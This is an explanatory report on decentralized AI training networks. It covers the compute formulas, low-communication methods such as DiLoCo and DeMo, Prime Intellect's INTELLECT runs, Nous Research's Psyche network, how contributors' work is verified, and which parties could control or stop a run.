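# Open decentralized AI training collectives: their scale, who is responsible for them, and the compute thresholds

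## What open decentralized training is and who takes part

Decentralized training means training a single AI model on hardware that many independent parties own and connect over the ordinary internet. A company, a foundation or a blockchain network usually coordinates the work. Contributors range from cloud firms and university labs to people with a gaming computer at home. Many of these projects call themselves open, which can mean that anyone with suitable hardware may join without approval (permissionless participation), or that the organizers publish the finished parameters for anyone to download (open weights). A project may be open in only one of these senses. AI laws can be hard to apply to this arrangement because they tend to be written for one identifiable developer, and some base duties on the amount of computation used to train a model.

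### How training works and how to measure it

A language model is a large mathematical function whose parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the model learns from large bodies of text, which are split into tokens (words or pieces of words). It repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training software compares each prediction with the actual next token. The software then uses the error to calculate the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each parameter to improve the prediction and how strongly a small change would affect it. Processing one batch of text and slightly adjusting all the parameters is called a step, and a large run takes hundreds of thousands of steps.

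The standard measure of the work involved is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted roughly two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction for one token, and about twice as many again to compute the gradient. That makes six per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

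*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by the number of parameters and the number of tokens puts its training compute at about 6 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The same formula gives the European Commission's figure of 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for an example model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, as reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

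The formula is an approximation. It leaves out a usually smaller term that grows with the length of the passages, and it ignores time when hardware sits idle. It also does not measure model quality. Two runs with equal FLOP can produce models of quite different ability if one trained less efficiently, and decentralized runs are often somewhat less efficient.

### Why training normally stays in one data center

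The simplest way to use many chips at once is data parallelism. Each chip, or group of chips, holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different share of the batch. At every step, they exchange gradients and apply the same averaged update, so the copies stay identical.

A gradient contains one number for each parameter, so it is about as large as the model. For 10 billion parameters at 32 bits each, that is 320 gigabits. Jaghouar and colleagues report speeds of up to 3.2 terabits per second for InfiniBand, a networking technology for data centers, and 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second for the links between their own contributors. Sending the gradient once would take a tenth of a second over InfiniBand and more than ten minutes over the slowest of those links. Home connections are slower still. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers training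 DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion parameters, at an upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Each exchange would take about eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years.

A second problem with lockstep is that one slow or broken machine holds up all the others. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, cite Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 chips, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. Meta owned a stable cluster and could restart from saved copies. A pool of machines is less stable because their owners may switch them off at any moment.

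### Low-communication training

Low-communication methods let distant computers train one model while exchanging far less data. The best known is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *DiLoCo* (2023). Every participant starts each round with the same parameters and trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data, typically for 500 steps, without communicating with the others. It then calculates how much each parameter has changed since the start of the round, and this set of changes is called the pseudo-gradient. The participants average their pseudo-gradients, use the result to update the shared model, and begin the next round from there.

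Three contributors might each start with the same parameter at 2.0 and, after 500 steps on different texts, have values of 2.6, 2.2 and 1.8. The changes are +0.6, +0.2 and −0.2, which average +0.2, so under plain averaging all three start the next round at 2.2. A real run does this for billions of parameters at once. DiLoCo also adds momentum, so if earlier rounds raised the parameter too, the shared value can end up somewhat above 2.2. Douillard and colleagues found that this worked considerably better than plain averaging.

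In the main experiment, eight participants trained a model of 150 million parameters, which reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 15.02. Conventional training with the same data and computation, but an exchange at every step, reached 15.30. Exchanging less often made results slightly worse, with perplexity 2.9% higher when exchanges came every 1,000 steps than when they came every 50. The models were small, with at most 400 million parameters, and the experiment took place inside one company, so it tested the mathematics but not cooperation among strangers.

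Chips spend much more of their time computing when they exchange data less often. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) consider a hypothetical case where a training step takes 4 seconds and an exchange over the internet takes 60. If the chips exchange data after every step, they compute for 4 seconds out of every 64, or 6.25% of the time. If they exchange data every 500 steps, they compute for more than 97% of the time.

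Developers combine this with ways of shrinking each message. Quantization rounds the numbers so that each takes, for example, 8 bits instead of 32. Sparsification sends only some of the changes, often the largest, and software can store the rest and add them to a later message. Streaming DiLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo, spreads out the traffic by sending the model in fragments while computation continues.

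The loss in quality is less settled than the reduction in traffic. Drawing on later work by Charles and colleagues, Epoch AI estimates that going from one copy to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Its extrapolation to 10,000 participants gives a factor of six, but Epoch AI calls this naive, and I would not rely on it. Kryś and colleagues cite the same work as finding that DiLoCo can outperform conventional training in certain settings and becomes more effective as models get larger. These findings are compatible, since adding copies can hurt performance even if DiLoCo works better with larger models.

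Averaging whole copies also requires each contributor to have enough memory for the entire model. An alternative is to split the model so that each machine holds only some of its layers. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practices on problems and receives scores for its answers, also suits slow links, because much of the work is generating answers, which separate machines can do on their own and send back as text.

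### One organization or many

Companies with several data centers use the same methods. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Google owned the hardware and ran the training, so it is clear who was responsible. Kryś and colleagues criticize policy discussions for often conflating this "distributed" training with "decentralised" training, in which a community pools its hardware. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) make nearly the same distinction in *Beyond A Single AI Cluster*, between "organizational" and "community-driven" decentralization. Calling the first kind "multi-site training" is plainer and reserves "decentralized" for runs with many independent owners.

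Kryś and colleagues' definition of decentralised training also requires that there be no central coordinating entity. Their own example, INTELLECT-1, fits this condition badly. Many parties owned its hardware, but the company Prime Intellect developed the training system, and the participating machines reported every two seconds to a master record, which removed any that stopped reporting. Ownership of the hardware is much easier to distribute than control of the run.

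The same authors recognize that control can persist. They distinguish algorithmic centralization, where all updates pass through a single server, from operational centralization, where an organization assigns work and monitors the machines. A network free of both would have no obvious point at which anyone could intervene. In 2025 they observed that no training protocol was yet fully decentralized, though developers stated this as a goal. A year later, Avraham and colleagues at the company Pluralis wrote that their own permissionless run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

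Volunteers were pooling their computers long before they used them to train AI models. Folding@home, which simulates proteins, had over 700,000 volunteers and a capacity of 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second in April 2020, a figure that forecasters now use as a yardstick for pooled AI training. Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues (2021) explain in *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* that few volunteer projects had tried machine learning because training a single model requires far more communication than running many small, independent tasks. In their own experiment, 40 volunteers with 91 devices, helped by 16 cloud machines from the organizers, trained a Bengali language model, sahajBERT, in eight days. It had 17 million parameters and performed comparably to a much larger multilingual model. Even with cooperative volunteers, the project used an allowlist of participants and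 depended on a few "backbone" computers, at least one of which had to be online at all times.

### The roles among which responsibility could fall

In a decentralized training run, several parties share work that a single company would otherwise do. The run operator chooses the model, data and settings and can start or stop the run. Contributors supply the computing power, and validators check the contributors' work and decide which of it counts and earns payment. If the run uses a blockchain, token holders own tradable units that may let them vote on rules or funds. Developers write the software, a publisher releases the weights, and hosting companies rent out the machines or store the files. The powers below are typical but vary with a network's design.

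| Role | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the software | The code, and any reports that running copies send back | New versions; existing copies can keep running |
| Run operator | Model, data, settings and overall progress | The run, so far as it depends on the operator's servers or permissions |
| Contributor | Its own machine and share of the work; all of the weights or only a part | Its own participation |
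| Validator | The contributions it checks and their scores | Credit and payment for a contribution |
| Token holder | Public records of votes and payments | Funding or rule changes, if it has enough votes |
| Publisher of the weights | The saved or finished model | Further downloads from its own page, but no copies already taken |
| Hosting company | Customer accounts, network traffic, stored files | Machines and files on its own service |

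The same party often appears in several rows. Prime Intellect developed the training software for INTELLECT-1, led the run, and published the weights through Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. In other networks, the rows may list different people who have never met, and each can claim, with some truth, that others held the decisive power.

How final a shutdown is depends partly on how much of the model each contributor holds. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) notes that in an early volunteer run every node had a copy of the weights. Contributors with full copies could, in principle, regroup and continue after the operator had left. In Agora, Pluralis's system, each contributor's machine holds only one section of the model, so no single contributor could do this. Pluralis has no privileged access to contributors' machines and cannot switch them off, but it can withhold things the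 run needs, such as the program that admits new machines or its own nodes, which do the averaging.

A hosting company can cut off a customer in minutes, but it may know the least about a training run of anyone involved, because it may see only one of many participating machines. Kryś and colleagues suggest that providers might be able to use data volumes and internet addresses to detect that scattered machines are training one model, but that this will be hard unless they share information with each other.

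Validators and token holders are harder to classify. A validator that rejects one bad update is doing quality control. But if a few validators, or the holders of most of the votes, can cut off payment to everybody, they may be able to end a run they didn't start. A network's written rules only partly determine who has this power, because a formal vote gives other participants little control if one company holds most of the tokens or the only working server.

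The first thing to find out about any particular run is how large it was, in parameters, tokens and FLOP, and how many separate parties supplied the hardware. The second is who decided on the model, the data, the settings and the terms of entry. The third is who could have stopped the run, how, and whether it would have stayed stopped once other people had copies of the weights.

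## Prime Intellect's INTELLECT runs

The startup Prime Intellect produced three language models under the name INTELLECT between October 2024 and November 2025. Outside contributors lent the chips for pretraining the first. For the second, they generated practice answers for an existing model. The company trained the third on a single cluster that it ran itself.

Johannes Hagemann and Vincent Weisser founded Prime Intellect. In April 2024 the company announced $5.5 million in funding for a platform where researchers could build open-source models together, as Rowe (2024) reported in *Fortune*. The same day, it argued in *State-of-the-art in Decentralized Training* (2024) that open-source developers could not match the largest firms' clusters and would have to train across thousands of smaller ones around the world. It conceded that nobody had yet trained a state-of-the-art model this way.

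### INTELLECT-1: pretraining on lent machines

Pretraining took 42 days in October and November 2024. It began on four nodes, each a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, and grew to at most 14 nodes, or 112 chips. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, 30 independent providers took part, with machines in up to eight data centers on three continents. The contributors they thank include Hugging Face, the research firm SemiAnalysis, and many individuals who gave only an online handle.

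The company's training software, PRIME, used DiLoCo between nodes. The nodes synchronized every 100 steps, or about every 38 minutes, a more cautious setting than the usual 500 steps. Synchronizing every 100 steps instead of every step, and rounding each number from 32 bits to 8, cut the traffic 400-fold. An exchange typically took 103 seconds when all the nodes were in the United States and 469 seconds when they spanned the globe. The chips therefore spent about 96% of the time computing in the United States arrangement and 83% in the global one.

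New nodes joined every few days. Each one copied the current model from another contributor's node, which took 30 to 60 minutes, while all the other nodes paused. PRIME could also let the other nodes keep working during the copying, but the developers chose the pause because they had seen small jumps in the new nodes' errors without it. A node that shut down as planned sent a signal first. If a node crashed, the system dropped it after six seconds without a signal. The run handled gradual changes well, but when 4 of 12 nodes dropped out at once, the company had to resume from a saved copy of the model.

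All INTELLECT-1 nodes had to connect through a private network on the commercial service Tailscale. The network's administrator decides which machines can join, so participation was in effect whitelisted.

Prime Intellect also made the choices that shaped the model. It took the architecture from Meta's Llama 3 and chose the mix of training text, 55% of which initially came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and 20% from a collection of computer code. About four-fifths of the way through, it raised FineWeb-Edu's share to 80% and halved that of code. Contributors did influence the length of the run, because the company kept the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) constant for most of it and so could set the number of training tokens according to how much computing power arrived. A contributor who disliked the data could do little more than withdraw a machine. Dong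 and colleagues use INTELLECT-1 as their example of community-driven decentralization, a term that suits the ownership of the hardware but describes the decision-making poorly.

INTELLECT-1 performed roughly as well as conventional models from early 2023. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 37.5%. Meta's LLaMA-7B, trained on the same number of tokens, scored 35.1%, and LLaMA-13B scored 46.9%. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, INTELLECT-1 scored 72.3%, below LLaMA-7B's 78.2%. INTELLECT-1 is larger than LLaMA-7B and took more computation to train, so these scores may indicate some loss of efficiency. But the two models were trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of decentralized training. Further training with tools from Arcee AI raised INTELLECT-1's MMLU score to 49.9%.

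### INTELLECT-2: reinforcement learning with outside help

A contributor to INTELLECT-1 needed a server with eight data-center chips. Generating answers for reinforcement learning can be done on less powerful machines, and Prime Intellect designed its second run, in April and May 2025, to take advantage of this. In the launch announcement, *INTELLECT-2*, the company invited anyone to "permissionlessly contribute" different kinds of hardware.

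The run started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. Its developer, Alibaba's Qwen team, had already put it through a good deal of reinforcement learning. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe a process that went as follows:

1. A contributor installed the company's software, which checked the machine and registered it on a blockchain ledger. The machine then waited for a signed invitation from the orchestrator, the server that coordinated the run.
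2. The company's training cluster sent out the latest version of the model, 62 gigabytes in size, through relay servers. This took 14 minutes on average.
3. Each machine drew its problems from a pool of 259,000 mathematics and 26,000 programming tasks. A formula based on the machine's address, the current step and its earlier submissions determined which ones it got.
4. The machine generated answers and uploaded them with a short code that summarized the computation.
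5. Validators checked the upload. If it failed, the system penalized the machine and expelled it.
6. The training cluster gathered 4,096 accepted answers, 16 for each of 256 problems, and used them to update the model. The new version then went out to the contributors.

A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0, with a deduction for straying from a requested length. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's score with the average for the same problem. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25, so (leaving aside length and scaling) each right answer counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25, and the update makes the right ones more likely. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the comparison gives no signal. The system discarded such problems and requested more answers, which also increased the outside machines' share of the work.

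These stages overlapped, so while the cluster was updating the model, outside machines were already working on later problems with a version at least two steps old. In earlier tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the company had found that delays of up to four steps did no harm. The overlap avoided most of the waiting that slow connections would have caused.

The outside machines generated answers, which took about 4.5 times as much computation as updating the model, so they did roughly four-fifths of the work. Only the company's cluster calculated changes to the parameters, and the company also ran the validators, the relay servers and the orchestrator. Entry was permissionless, meaning that nobody had to know or approve the contributor, but the orchestrator had to invite each machine and the company could block any that misbehaved.

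### How TOPLOC checked the answers

Contributors who are rewarded for answers can cheat by running a smaller model and passing off its output as the large model's. Prime Intellect developed TOPLOC to catch this. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of intermediate numbers for every token. The contributor's software condensed these numbers into a short code every 32 tokens. A validator then ran the finished answer through the genuine model and compared the resulting numbers with the code. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so an ordinary digital fingerprint, which changes completely if a single digit changes, would not work. TOPLOC's code allows for small differences while still revealing large ones.

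A validator can check an answer up to 100 times faster than a contributor's machine can generate it, because a model has to write an answer one token at a time but can process a finished one all at once. Validators also examined only a random sample, which contributors could not predict. According to *TOPLOC* (2025), the code takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 80 kilobytes for an answer of 10,000 tokens. In the paper's experiments, the method detected every unauthorized change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

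A valid code shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A contributor could cheat by generating an answer with a small model and then running the large one over it once to obtain the code. The validators therefore also checked the probability that the large model assigned to each token, because text from another model contains many tokens that the large model would rarely generate. They also rejected answers that broke off at an implausible point, and the formula for assigning problems kept contributors from picking easy ones.

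The scores look less secure. Contributors' machines ran the programs that the model wrote, and Jaghouar and colleagues describe checking only that the reported scores fell within set bounds. A dishonest contributor who reported a wrong answer as right would still have passed this check.

### The gain over QwQ-32B

Jaghouar and colleagues report that the run improved on QwQ-32B in mathematics and programming, with a slight drop in following instructions. The scores, in percent, were these:

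| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

Differences this small are weak evidence of any improvement. The AIME 2024 test has 30 questions, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, more than INTELLECT-2's gain. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the random seed produced standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in such scores for models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. It also found that most attempts to improve one small reasoning model by further reinforcement learning brought no meaningful gain. Scores for a model of 32 billion parameters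 may fluctuate less, and averaging over many attempts reduces the noise, but a lead of 2.2 points on one test and 0.1 on its successor is hard to distinguish from chance.

Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the modest result to QwQ-32B's earlier reinforcement learning, which had left little room for improvement. They also wanted users to be able to set how long the model reasons before answering, but the run was too short for the model to learn this. INTELLECT-2 provides much stronger evidence that strangers' machines can contribute to a training run than that the run improved the model.

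### INTELLECT-3: a single cluster

Prime Intellect released its third model in November 2025. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports two months of work on 512 Nvidia H200 chips in 64 servers, connected by InfiniBand links of 400 gigabits per second. By the definition used here, this was not decentralized training. The company again built on another developer's model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base from the Chinese company Z.ai, which has 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for any one token.

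The company first trained the model on worked examples, many of which a DeepSeek model had generated, and then applied reinforcement learning. The first round of examples alone came to about 217 billion tokens. Training on them took about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, counting only the active parameters, or a quarter of the compute used to pretrain INTELLECT-1. For reinforcement learning, 44 servers generated answers and 16 updated the model.

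The fairest comparison is with GLM-4.5-Air, Z.ai's finished version of the same base model. INTELLECT-3 scored higher on all six tests in the comparison, including AIME 2024 (90.8% against 84.6%), AIME 2025 (88.0% against 82.0%) and a newer version of LiveCodeBench (69.3% against 61.5%). These three gains are several times larger than INTELLECT-2's. INTELLECT-3 scored lower on five of the six tests than GLM-4.6, a later Z.ai model with more than three times as many parameters.

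Slow connections would not necessarily have prevented the company from using outside machines again. At INTELLECT-2's average transfer speed, sending out a model of this size would have taken about 45 minutes, or nearly two training steps, and the INTELLECT-3 run accepted answers from versions up to eight steps old. But fast links allowed the company to replace the model on the generating machines in the middle of an answer, and each step took more than twice as long without doing so.

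Outsiders still contributed to INTELLECT-3, but they no longer supplied chips for the run itself. The programming exercises drew heavily on SYNTHETIC-2, a dataset Prime Intellect had generated earlier that year with the help of contributors' machines. The company took the training tasks from its Environments Hub, a public registry that anyone can add to.

### From pooled computing to a cloud business

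Prime Intellect does not appear to have done another decentralized training run after INTELLECT-2. The last collaborative computing project in its announcements up to June 2026 is SYNTHETIC-2, from July 2025, which produced four million examples of step-by-step reasoning but no model.

In July 2026, Prime Intellect raised $130 million at a $1 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (2026). Radical Ventures led the round, and the investment arms of Nvidia, Intel and Dell took part. The company claimed more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualized revenue in its funding announcement, which Intel Capital published as *Prime Intellect Raises $130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack*.

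Prime Intellect now mainly sells a service for adapting open models to customers' own tasks. The payments company Ramp, for example, used it to train a 35-billion-parameter model that searches spreadsheets. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, says the training service of October 2026 runs on chips that Prime Intellect manages. The funding announcement promises "ever-larger compute clusters" and does not mention decentralized training.

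The idea of pooling hardware has not entirely disappeared. Intel Capital says it invested partly because Prime Intellect can gather idle capacity from data centers around the world and train across it. This could still be decentralized training in the technical sense, but the data centers would be suppliers under contract, and either Prime Intellect or its customer would decide what to train.

### Who owned and controlled the runs

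Jaghouar and colleagues describe INTELLECT-1 as "community-driven", and its contributors donated the use of their machines. However, Prime Intellect, Inc. is a corporation in which investors have bought stakes, which suggests that the community did not own the result.

INTELLECT-2's ledger also listed the owner of the training run separately from the work of each contributor. Contributors could therefore prove how much computing power they had supplied, and a company could use such a record to credit or pay them later. But a record of work does not by itself give contributors a share in the model or a vote on how to train it.

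Open weights are a more substantial form of sharing, and Prime Intellect published them for all three models, along with the underlying software. But anyone can download them, so contributors got no special benefit from the release. It also gave them no say over the company's next run.

Prime Intellect could have ended either decentralized run. It could have stopped INTELLECT-2 just by switching off its training cluster, because the outside machines could produce answers but could not use them to improve the model. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that the orchestrator was a potential single point of failure. The company planned to replace it with a peer-to-peer system, but would still have controlled the training cluster. INTELLECT-1 was somewhat less dependent on the company, because each node held the full model and could train it.

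Contributors to either run would have needed someone to admit machines, choose the settings and coordinate the work if they wanted to continue without Prime Intellect. To continue INTELLECT-2, they would also have needed someone with a cluster large enough to update the model. Whoever took on these tasks would have become the new run operator.

All three runs therefore had an accountable operator. Contributors would have been harder to trace, since most of the 18 names in the INTELLECT-2 acknowledgments are online handles. Eight of the 18 had already appeared in the acknowledgments for INTELLECT-1. But a regulator would not have needed to find any of them to learn who had chosen the data or to have the training stopped.

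## Nous Research's Psyche network

Nous Research, an AI startup, designed its Psyche network so that no company server would coordinate the training, whereas Prime Intellect could have stopped INTELLECT-2 by switching off its own servers. A program on the Solana blockchain keeps the list of participating machines, assigns their work and moves the run from one phase to the next. According to Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche*, runs therefore proceed with "no human intermediary". But Nous chose the models and the data, and its largest run was open only to approved contributors. Nous also moved on from that run, apparently long before its planned end.

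Nous was already known for Hermes, a series of open-weight chat models. In April 2025 the cryptocurrency investor Paradigm invested $50 million in Nous, valuing its crypto tokens at $1 billion, as Schwartz (2025) reported in *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup*. Nous's Karan Malhotra told SiliconANGLE (2025) that many of the company's researchers had opposed adding a blockchain. They changed their minds after a breakthrough in decentralized training, presumably the company's method for shrinking the messages between machines.

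### Sending only the most important part of each update

DiLoCo reduces traffic by having contributors exchange updates less often, while Nous's method keeps the exchange at every step but makes each message tiny. Nous Research's *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* puts the reduction at 1,000 to 10,000 times. Bowen Peng and Jeffrey Quesnelle of Nous developed the original version, DeMo (Decoupled Momentum Optimization), with OpenAI co-founder Diederik Kingma. Nous then built the DisTrO family of methods on DeMo.

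DeMo works on the momentum, a running average of past gradients that smooths out the adjustments to the model. In conventional training, all machines have the same momentum, and they can keep it identical only by exchanging full gradients. DeMo lets each machine build up its own. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* explains what happens at each step:

1. Each machine computes a gradient on its share of the data and adds it to its own momentum.
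2. It converts the momentum into a sum of waves of different frequencies, using the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG software also uses to compress images.
3. It picks out the largest waves and sends only their sizes and positions to the other machines.
4. Every machine combines the waves it has received, reverses the transform and adjusts the model.

Suppose a small piece of the momentum consists of the numbers 8, 7, 5 and 4. The transform turns them into four waves of sizes 12, 3.15, 0 and −0.22. If a machine sends only the first two sizes, the other machines can reconstruct the original numbers as 8.06, 6.85, 5.15 and 3.94, which is close, from half as many values. Real momentum is less regular, so more gets lost, but whatever a machine leaves out stays in its own momentum and can be sent later. DeMo sends the largest waves at any frequency, rather than always favoring low frequencies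 as JPEG software does, because otherwise some kinds of change would hardly ever reach the other machines.

For Psyche, Nous further cut the messages to less than a third of their size by sending only whether each wave is positive or negative. In the example, the messages would show that the first two waves are positive, but not that one is almost four times as large as the other. Nous found that the sizes carried practically no useful information.

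Psyche's machines also start each training step while still sending the results of the previous one, so they don't apply the results of step 0 until step 2. Because the messages grow more slowly than the model, Nous expects slow connections to matter less for larger models.

### The coordinator program

The coordinator is a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that runs when participants send it transactions. It holds a description of the training run and the list of participants. The contributors' machines, which Psyche calls clients, do the training and send updates directly to each other rather than through the blockchain. The training text comes from a data provider, which can be a server or a copy on each client's disk.

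Psyche divides a run into epochs of, for example, 500 steps. Each epoch goes through the same phases:

1. **Waiting.** The coordinator waits until a minimum number of clients have connected.
2. **Warmup.** Clients download the latest version of the model, either from Hugging Face or in pieces from each other.
3. **Training.** The coordinator supplies a random number that determines which data each client gets. The clients train and exchange their results.
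4. **Witnessing.** Clients picked at random report whose results have arrived. The run then continues with the next step.
5. **Cooldown.** The epoch ends after its last step, or earlier if too few clients or witnesses remain. Some clients save the model, and the cycle starts again.

Owners can withdraw their machines between epochs without disrupting training, and Nous hopes this will encourage them to contribute chips that would otherwise sit idle. If a machine crashes in the middle of an epoch, the other clients report that its results are missing. After enough reports, the coordinator removes it and the remaining clients take over its data.

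### Checking the work

A witness's report takes the form of a Bloom filter, a compact record used to check whether an item is on a list. It sometimes wrongly indicates that an item is on the list, but it never misses one that is. This is enough to establish that a client sent something, but not that the client did the training honestly.

Checking this work is harder than checking INTELLECT-2's answers. Nous's approach is to have two clients train on the same data and compare the results, so checking a piece of work takes as much computation as doing it. The results also never match exactly. There are rounding differences, which TOPLOC also had to allow for, and the clients' copies of the model drift slightly apart because they exchange only partial updates.

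Nous therefore measures how similar two results are. One measure, the Jaccard index, is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. If two clients each send 64 waves and 56 of them are at the same positions, the index is 56/72, or 0.78. Because a cheat might fool any single measure, a second counts the positions at which the results differ and a third adds up the differences in value. Deciding how much difference to tolerate is hard, because a strict limit would exclude honest clients and a loose one would let an attacker push the model slightly in the same direction at every step.

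The front page of Psyche's documentation describes a system whose participants don't have to trust each other. Nous Research concedes that a practical way of verifying their work is "still an open problem". In the meantime, the company relied on choosing its contributors, announcing that it would whitelist machines for the test network after central screening and make the network permissionless over time.

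### Consilience: 40 billion parameters

Nous had tested the software in 2024 by training a 15-billion-parameter model on machines from Oracle, Northern Data, Lambda Labs, Crusoe and the Andromeda Cluster, all suppliers of data-center computing. The run lasted more than 11,000 steps, and some machines joined partway through.

For the first run on Psyche's test network, Nous planned to train Consilience, a model with 40 billion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens. This would have taken about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 80 times as much as INTELLECT-1. Most of the text came from two collections of web pages, FineWeb and FineWeb-2. The rest was code, which Nous repeated about five times to reach a trillion tokens. The company left out datasets designed to raise test scores because it wanted a model that reflected human writing as a whole.

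The only independent scores come from a rival project. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, tested a version of Consilience that had processed 1.2 trillion tokens, 6% of the plan. That is about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, still nearly five times INTELLECT-1's total. They ran INTELLECT-1 through the same tests, with these results in percent:

| Test | Guessing | Consilience | INTELLECT-1 |
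|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25 | 24.2 | 32.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 25 | 31.1 | 44.8 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 25 | 55.8 | 71.8 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 25 | 35.2 | 43.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 25 | 63.7 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 50 | 57.0 | 63.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 50 | 76.1 | 77.4 |

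INTELLECT-1 scored higher than Consilience on every test, though it had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on slightly less text. Consilience's PIQA and HellaSwag scores show that it had learned something, but its MMLU score was no better than random guessing.

An unfinished model is at a disadvantage in such a comparison because developers usually lower the learning rate and switch to better text toward the end of a run, which tends to raise scores. Prime Intellect, for example, switched to better data late in INTELLECT-1's run. Nous's choice of general text probably also lowered the model's scores, and the heavy compression or the two-step delay may have made the training less effective. Nobody trained the same model conventionally on the same data, so these causes can't be separated.

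### How Consilience ended

Nous signaled the end of the Consilience run in *The Next Phase of Psyche*, a post that followed the release of its Hermes 4 models in 2025. The post says Consilience showed that training over the internet works at this scale, and that Nous would now move "from provability to performance" and train several other models in parallel. It gives no end date, final token count or test scores. Lidin and colleagues still called Consilience "ongoing" in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with Nous's account.

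Officially, then, Nous ended the run because it had served its purpose. The model's scores may also have been a reason, since processing the remaining 94% of the text would have been an expensive way to improve a model that was behind a much smaller one. Nous has not confirmed this. In either case, the company, not the smart contract, decided that Psyche should do something else.

### Hermes 4.3 and its conventionally trained twin

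Nous's next plan included small comparison runs to find the best mixture of training text, and a new Hermes model. It built that model, Hermes 4.3, from ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model with 36 billion parameters, and released it in December 2025. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* calls it the company's first production model whose post-training (the further training that turns a pretrained model into a usable assistant) was done entirely on Psyche.

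The run used 24 nodes and processed 144,000 tokens per second. Nous doesn't give the total, but at that speed a day's training comes to about 12 billion tokens and 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP. The run would have taken about three weeks to use as much compute as INTELLECT-1. Sending the updates caused no delay, because each transfer finished before the next round of computing did.

Nous also trained the same base model conventionally and reports that the Psyche version did better on a set of tests. This comparison is more informative than anything known about Consilience, because both versions started from the same model. But the conventional version used a different optimizer, AdamW, and Nous trained each version only once, so a small lead could be luck. The result is good evidence that training on Psyche did no serious damage, but weaker evidence that Psyche is better. It also concerns only post-training,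 which usually takes far less computation than pretraining. Nous published the conventional version too, so others can repeat the comparison.

The 24 nodes were in data centers connected over the open internet, but Nous doesn't name their owners. Nous may have rented all of them itself, in which case Hermes 4.3 was trained in a multi-site run that used a blockchain rather than through decentralized training.

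### Psyche in 2026

Nous does not appear to have announced any new model from Psyche in 2026. As of May 2026, the newest Psyche discussions listed on its forum were from October 2025. This is only weak evidence of inactivity, since smaller runs could have gone ahead without an announcement.

The company continued to train models. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) presents a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B that Nous retrained in November to stop it from repeating the Chinese government's line on political topics. *Nous Research Releases Arete-27B...* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that the training used AdamW and not DisTrO, which suggests that Nous didn't use Psyche. It would have had little reason to, because the job used only about 53 million tokens, took thousands of times less compute than INTELLECT-1, and needed no pooled hardware.

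### What the contract decides and what people decide

The phrase "no human intermediary" is accurate for the routine work of a run. Nobody at Nous has to hand out data or decide when an epoch is over. But a smart contract can only apply the settings that somebody has given it, including the model, the source of the data, the length of an epoch and the minimum number of clients. For Psyche, the decisions divided roughly as follows:

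| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| Model, data and planned length of Consilience | Nous |
| Approval of contributors | Central screening, which Nous announced |
| Division of data among clients, choice of witnesses | Smart contract, using random numbers |
| Start and end of each epoch | Smart contract, using preset limits |
| Removal of a crashed machine | Smart contract, after reports from other clients |
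| Move from Consilience to other models | Nous |
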